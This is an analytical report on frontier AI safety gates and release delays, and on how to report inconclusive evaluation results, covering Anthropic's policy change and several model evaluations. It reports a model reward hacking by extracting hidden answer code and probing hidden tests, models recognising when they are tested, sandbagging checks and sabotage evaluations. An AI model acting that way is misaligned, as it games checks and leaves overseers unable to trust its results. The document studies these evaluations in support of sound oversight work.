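A written capability threshold clearly contributed to only two of the ten delays. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if 3.7 Sonnet proved dangerous enough, and OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for Astra at the Critical level. The July and September pauses followed break-outs. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a behavioural standard, which is also a gate but does not depend on how dangerous a model's abilities are.

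Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. This was the longest delay with a known end, but no gate required it because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold then.

In every delay whose ending is known, the company accepted weaker evidence or changed the conditions of the work rather than proving a model safe. The gates were strict enough to interrupt the work, but the companies that set them could also decide when it resumed.

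### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Another gate would have caused a much longer delay, but Anthropic withdrew it before it did. Earlier versions of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards that the company had to introduce. Axios summarises this as a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February.

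The new version lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and separately those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and will publicly grade its progress toward the roadmap's goals, which are not "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its models, including any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances.

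Anthropic said it made the change because the evidence about thresholds had remained ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the requirements at the higher levels would be very hard for a single company to meet. Anthropic could have kept the gate by defining those requirements loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

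### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he speaks for himself and not for Anthropic. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and he says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. He and METR wanted to make companies build safeguards faster, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to create more agreement about the risks.

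He thinks the old policy partly succeeded at the first of these by making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak on the most dangerous subjects. That took work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common requirement to meet. He is less sure about security, where a focus on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from more ordinary improvements.

The next set of requirements was much harder to meet. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models reached the higher thresholds for weapons and automated research. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models tightly enough to have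 a similar effect.

He also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do little good because competitors would carry on. A pause might still help if it persuaded governments to act, but he expects the "zone of ambiguity" to last a long time and believes most people would see a pause during it as crying wolf.

An impossible requirement also motivated staff less than the earlier level, which had given them an urgent goal they could reach. The goals for the next level were "daunting and abstract", so staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. On this account, a gate can be so strict that it no longer leads staff to build safeguards, even before it has delayed any model.

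### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Karnofsky writes that risk assessment at Anthropic felt "subject to distortive pressures". The more a company has to give up after declaring that its model has crossed a threshold, the more reason it has to conclude that the model is still below it.

Suppose Heron's developer would lose 20 units, through harm, lawsuits and lost trust, if it failed to declare a crossing that had happened. If a declaration requires only better classifiers, and the developer would lose 1 unit by adding them, it does best to declare a crossing once the chance of one exceeds 5 per cent. If a declaration requires a long pause, and the developer would lose 15 units by pausing, it does best to wait until the chance exceeds 75 per cent. Evidence that put the chance at 40 per cent would therefore lead to a declaration under the first policy but not the second. If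 the developer would lose more than 20 units by pausing, and considered only its own losses, it would never declare a crossing, even with proof.

This can happen without anyone lying, because evaluators choose which tests to count, how to grade borderline answers and whether to order one more study, and each choice can lean slightly towards the conclusion that avoids the penalty. A severe penalty may therefore make a policy look stricter on paper while raising the amount of evidence evaluators require before admitting that the penalty applies.

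Karnofsky worked on these assessments, so his account is useful evidence that the pressure exists, though he also had a policy change to defend. The Astra case is partly a counterexample. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, even though this meant pausing some of its work. But it did not formally find that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, when the safeguards were ready and the finding no longer prevented release.

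Anthropic's later conduct fits Karnofsky's argument. In November, after version 3 of its policy had removed the commitment to pause, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. However, a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose such information, so it is unclear how much the lighter policy contributed to the disclosure.

Lighter consequences give a developer less reason to avoid a declaration, but a declaration with no consequences protects nobody. Another remedy is to give the decision to someone who does not bear those consequences. Amodei moves in this direction in his November essay, where he proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations and suggests that new legislation could let a federal centre determine when a pause is warranted. Anthropic has also given some outside evaluators what it calls "employee-like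 access".

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports audits and embedded evaluators but doubts that they have enough power. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules without revealing much, and major developers already use outside testers but don't have to obey them. He adds that the evaluators have so far received less than full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

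### Whether a commitment that can be withdrawn is a commitment

The main objection to version 3 is that Anthropic dropped its promise to stop just as it was about to matter. Such a promise matters only when a company would rather continue, and if the company can rewrite it at that point, it will do whatever it would have done without the promise. In 2025, after Anthropic dropped an earlier promise, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked what a commitment means if a company can go back on it without public scrutiny. Version 3 partly answers that complaint because Anthropic announced and explained the change, although scrutiny after the fact doesn't make a company keep its promise.

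Anthropic says it made the change before it reached the higher levels, so the old requirement had not yet taken effect. Less than nine months later, however, the company declared it had met its research threshold. Because Anthropic had revised the threshold in the meantime, this doesn't prove that the old policy would have required a pause by then.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that the company let people believe the policy was more binding than it was. He also argues that a company that predicts badly may bind itself to a rigid rule that is very burdensome and does little for safety. Its staff may then try to satisfy the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose.

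METR's original 2023 proposal allowed a developer to continue without adequate safeguards if its competitors posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks. But the developer had to tell its employees, its board and government authorities that it was using this exception and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that the wording assumed clearer evidence than evaluations can provide. Still, the exception would have forced a company to make a much more damaging admission than a Risk Report that describes a gap in safeguards.

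Karnofsky's case also contains a tension. He says these policies can work without being ironclad because a company is embarrassed to fall short of a standard it set for itself. Yet he also asks readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. If revising a standard isn't embarrassing, a company about to miss one can avoid embarrassment by revising it first.

Both sides can be right about different gates. Anthropic was able to meet its jailbreak requirement and built real safeguards to do so, although it could have revised the requirement instead. It could not meet the requirement for protection against state-backed attackers in time, so it wrote a new policy. A revisable commitment seems able to speed up work that a company can finish, but much less able to stop the company when it can't finish the work.

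After dropping the commitment, Anthropic still held Mythos back until June and postponed pretraining in November. It acted alone both times, and no rule required either delay. Those delays lasted weeks or months, but the one Karnofsky feared might have lasted years.

### Delays that nobody announced

The ten cases come from two companies, and the table is unlikely to be complete. The companies supplied most of the dates, often after the event. OpenAI disclosed the end of its September pause three weeks afterwards, and Amodei publicly described the Mythos delay about four months after it ended. Companies may also have an incentive to publicise delays, which can make them look responsible.

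The most important gap in the public record is the kind of delay that a demand for complete verification would cause, in which a model waits for a clear verdict until a newer one replaces it. Suppose ten models fail to get a clear verdict at first. Six get one within a month, and their developers announce short delays. The other four wait until newer models replace them, and nobody mentions them. An outsider would count only six delays, none longer than a month.

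Three of the delays in the table began with too little evidence, and all three ended. Even if they were a random sample of all such delays, the share that never end could be as high as 63 per cent (the upper 95 per cent bound). They are not a random sample, because delays that end are much easier to report.

Loosening gates also keeps long delays out of the table. If Anthropic had kept its old policy and then reached the higher thresholds, the table might have included a pause of several years. The company changed the policy first, so the lack of such a pause doesn't show that a strict gate would have been harmless.

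## How to report an inconclusive result

Outsiders usually learn a model's safety test results from the report its developer publishes with it, called a system card, or from an outside evaluator's summary. When a test was inconclusive, a careless summary can make a lack of evidence look like a finding that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

In Heron's laboratory trial, seven of twenty novices finished an exercise with the model's help, and four of twenty finished without it. A useful report would start with the claim being tested, for example that Heron does not double a novice's chance of finishing. It would then give the developer's standard, set before the trial. Suppose the developer would accept the claim only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates was below 2. The ratio is 1.75, and the interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.

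That interval includes both no effect and a doubling, so the trial is inconclusive, but an increase of more than about fivefold would be hard to reconcile with these results. The report should then specify what a better answer would require, which here is a trial of 160 people lasting eight months, and which default rule applies in the meantime. With this information, readers who disagree with the developer can identify exactly what they dispute.

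### Four reasons a test may settle nothing

A report also has to explain why the result was inconclusive, because the right next step depends on the reason.

| Reason | How to recognise it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable values | Collect more data, or measure something that varies less by chance |
| Invalid test | A safe and a dangerous model would get similar results, or the result depends on a disputed scoring choice | Repair or replace the test |
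| Conflicting evidence | Tests that each seem sound point in different directions | Find out why they disagree, with a test that separates the explanations |
| A test the model has outgrown | The model scores near the maximum | Use a harder test |

More of the same testing helps only when the problem is too little data.

### A biology trial with few successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that had too little data to answer its main question. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Nobody told the participants which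 methods or materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chance of finishing by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

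Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the models really doubled the odds of success.

The paper's best-known figure, an increase of about 1.4 times, comes from an analysis that the researchers chose to do after seeing how few people had finished. They combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result measures something different, but its interval happens to have the same upper end, so the two are easy to confuse. Readers who see "1.4 times" next to "5.2 per cent against 6.6 per cent" could reasonably suspect a mistake. A summary should give the registered outcome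 first and say that the researchers chose to make the other estimate afterwards.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That is too strong if a doubling counts as substantial. It would be more accurate to say that the trial detected no effect on completion, and that its results suggest an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely but do not rule out a doubling. The researchers explain most of this in their discussion, and warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and better tools could help novices more.

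A larger trial could take about 100,000 hours of participants' time. If 6.6 per cent of novices finish without AI help, a developer would need about 320 people in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and each person would attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

Measuring partial progress takes fewer participants. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because the same people took part in many of the steps. But partial progress is a less direct measure of the danger, since a novice who gets further and then fails has still not made a virus. A developer that switches to this measure should say so and explain how much progress it would find worrying.

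### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had a different problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would check its work.

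| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The choice of how to count changes the estimate more than twentyfold. None of the intervals accounts for this, because each is calculated on the assumption that one way of counting is right. If METR had followed its usual method, it could have published 11.3 hours with an interval from 5 to 40, and the result would have looked routine. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR instead published all three estimates and said it did not consider any of them robust.

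The lowest and highest estimates still give a rough idea of what the model could have done honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model would have failed all those tasks without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes it would have completed them. Its honest performance probably lies between the two, though even the lower figure could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Leaving the attempts out is not a neutral compromise, because it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

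OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from cheating. OpenAI advises evaluators to show which successes they rejected and how much rejecting them changed the result.

More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the intervals, but the three estimates would still differ. METR thinks the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help. Closing the loopholes would help too. METR would also need longer tasks if the true figure is near 270 hours. The test was therefore invalid for this model, and its tasks may also have been too short to measure what the model can do.

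METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Those are reasonable grounds, and METR made clear that they were separate from the time-horizon test. A reader who distrusts OpenAI's scores therefore knows which part of the argument to discount.

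METR also found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. METR is drawing conclusions about two separate claims, though together they can look like one argument that no evidence could count against. Open cheating is evidence that the model behaves badly and that OpenAI's monitoring can catch bad behaviour. A report needs to state which claim each result supports, or readers may mistake reassurance about the monitoring for reassurance about the model.

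### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a summary that Apollo helped to write. Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model very often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time. It therefore wrote that its work "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

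Because the model seemed to recognise the tests, Apollo in effect gave its results a likelihood ratio of about 1. Anthropic reported that the testing "did not yield conclusive results". Reporting only that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment would have been true but misleading.

The UK AI Security Institute had similar concerns about the same model but did report findings. In three working days, it found no case in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged safety research on its set of tasks. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for two earlier models. But when the institute gave it pairs of conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, more often than either earlier model. So a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The institute listed this as a limitation, along with the possibility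 that the model would sabotage research only very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it.

The institute's statement is more useful than Apollo's as long as the limitations are reported with it. Someone else summarising the result can easily leave them out, and "found no sabotage" is much easier to quote than the paragraph that follows it.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and gave some support to Apollo's caution. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results. METR also pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which is similar to a failed positive control.

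Test results can still be useful when a model recognises that it is being tested. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, it let the model understand that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggests that it was not holding back. But Apollo found signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. Readers got both the favourable result and the reason to treat it with caution.

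For Opus 4.6, Apollo would have needed tests that the model could not distinguish from real use, or a way to stop it from reacting to the difference. Anthropic tried something like the second in its own experiments by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test.

### Tests that conflict and tests at their limit

The same system card describes a case of conflicting evidence. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it could easily rule out that a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, so the tests could no longer rule this out. But none of the 16 employees in an internal survey thought the model could do the job with current or near-future supporting software. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on the survey and on its staff's impressions of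 how the model handled long tasks.

Because Anthropic disclosed the conflict, readers can weigh the evidence. The survey was small, and its respondents worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. Some of them thought that sufficiently powerful software would already bring Opus 4.6 up to the threshold, and in one automated test, experimental software more than doubled the model's performance. The result was inconclusive by the scores fixed in advance, and Anthropic turned it into a favourable one by giving more weight to evidence that outsiders can't easily check. However, Anthropic also prepared the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, so less depended on its judgement.

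Averaging the scores and the survey would not have resolved the conflict. If the employees are right that the model fails on long, open-ended work, a test of such work should show it. Anthropic said it might build more long tasks, but might also have to rely more on expert judgement.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had a simpler problem, which was that they had become too easy. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each. Such a score shows that a model can do what the test requires, but not how much more it can do. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its existing benchmarks to track progress, and that internal tests had shown abilities the benchmarks did not capture. Evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound and say when a harder test will be ready. They should not call a later model "no more capable"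 just because it also scores close to 100 per cent.

### What reporting guidance asks for

Four documents advise evaluators on what to publish. All four recommend giving details of the method, but only two recommend stating what result would have counted as showing that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability or behaviour.

Kaur proposes a 22-entry template that a developer would fill in for each type of harm after a test that produced no harmful outputs. The developer would report the evidentiary threshold, the cost ratio and prior odds it is based on, the strongest claim the test supports, and the testers' success rate on a positive control. If the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur separately recommends that developers register their decision criteria before they decide on release.

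*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. For full credit, a developer must give the scores that would indicate that an ability is present or absent, and say whether it chose them before the test. In a sample entry, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence against the ability, while 60 per cent or more is only some evidence for it, and further testing is needed. Readers therefore know before they see the result that no score on that test could confirm the ability. The developer should also state what would falsify its conclusions, whether anyone notably disagreed with those conclusions, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

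A developer can meet this standard with a badly flawed test, as McCaslin and colleagues say. They designed the standard to judge reporting, not the tests or the safety of the model. It is meant to give outsiders enough detail to find the flaws.

OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators concentrates on whether a result is valid. OpenAI asks them to describe the claim, the system they tested, the budget and the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities. They should also explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, faulty questions, sandbagging and answers the model had already seen. If a score is still rising at the largest budget, they should call it a lower bound. The guidance does not call for a decision standard, which is understandable because outside evaluators don't decide on release. But a report could follow all of it and leave readers unsure whether any result would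 have changed the developer's plans.

The broadest guidance is the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian government published in a series by members of an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI. It recommends that evaluators explain the purpose of a test, disclose conflicts of interest and give confidence intervals in almost every case. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. It does not call for a pass mark or any other standard.

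| Guidance | Standard it asks for | Particular strength |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur | Evidentiary threshold, with the costs and prior odds behind it | Says what a clean result can support |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Scores that would rule an ability in or out, and when the developer chose them | Shows in advance which scores would settle nothing |
| OpenAI | None | Checks on whether the result is valid |
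| AAIMES Network | None | Uncertainty, conflicts of interest and what to withhold |

None of the four sources calls for reporting what the developer will do if the test is inconclusive, or what resources it would take to settle the question. Kaur comes closest by asking for the consequences of each error. A developer could follow McCaslin and colleagues on the scores and OpenAI on the validity checks, then add a sentence stating what it will do by default if the result is inconclusive.

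### Conclusions that the results do not support

Critics have long complained that the results in developers' reports often don't support the conclusions. A developer may report that its model matches human experts on several biology tests, then state that the model is below the dangerous level. If the developer doesn't explain why those scores are acceptable, or what scores would have changed its conclusion, readers can't tell whether the tests affected the decision.

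McCaslin and colleagues similarly found that many reports give too little information about how results informed judgements of danger. Kaur, in a preliminary review of nine public documents, found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. In its March review, METR objected to the strength of Anthropic's reasoning in several places.

A model can score high on a benchmark and still be safe. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models that did very well on biology benchmarks did not detectably help novices finish the laboratory work. A developer could reasonably argue from such evidence that its model knows a great deal but is of limited use to a novice. The developer would have to say that this argument rests on uncertain laboratory evidence, and couldn't cite the benchmark score as a reason to think the model safe.

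Lack of time may explain some of the gaps. McCaslin and colleagues point out that several teams often have to run and review these tests on a tight commercial schedule, which makes mistakes more likely.

### What evaluators may need to withhold

Some details are dangerous to publish. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold questions and answers about making weapons or attacking computer systems, and any methods they found for getting past a model's safeguards. It also recommends keeping much of a test set private, because later models may otherwise learn the answers in training. The developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it, and trusted public bodies can receive more detail than the general public.

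McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give the sensitive details it withholds to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and print a statement from that body in its report. Readers then don't have to take everything on trust. They also warn that publishing some results could draw malicious users' attention to a danger. This warning might apply to a list of the exact weapons that a developer could not rule out.

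These reasons rarely apply to the parts of a report that show a result was inconclusive. The name of a pathogen may be sensitive, but the number of trials, the confidence interval and the default rule usually are not. A developer that withholds those should explain why.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers need to know this because they would have no way to know if OpenAI had blocked a report.

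### A report on 520 clean prompts

After Heron's 520 clean prompts, its developer might write: "No harmful outputs were observed." Kaur criticises exactly this kind of statement. It would be just as true after five prompts as after five million, and many readers would take it to mean that Heron does not produce harmful outputs. It also gives no hint that the developer had set a standard and that the test had not met it. A report of about 150 words could include everything that is missing:

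> We tested whether Heron gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 direct requests for dangerous help. Before testing, we decided to accept this claim only if the upper 95 per cent confidence bound was below 0.1 per cent. We sent 520 separately written requests, once each, and two graders judged every answer harmless. The upper bound is 0.57 per cent, so the result is inconclusive. A model that answered 1 in 1,000 requests harmfully would still give 520 harmless answers 59 per cent of the time. The result is strong evidence against a rate of 1 per cent or more. We did not test jailbreaks. To meet our standard, we would need at least 2,475 more harmless answers to new requests, which would take about five weeks. Until then, only vetted laboratories can use Heron, under the default rule we set before testing.
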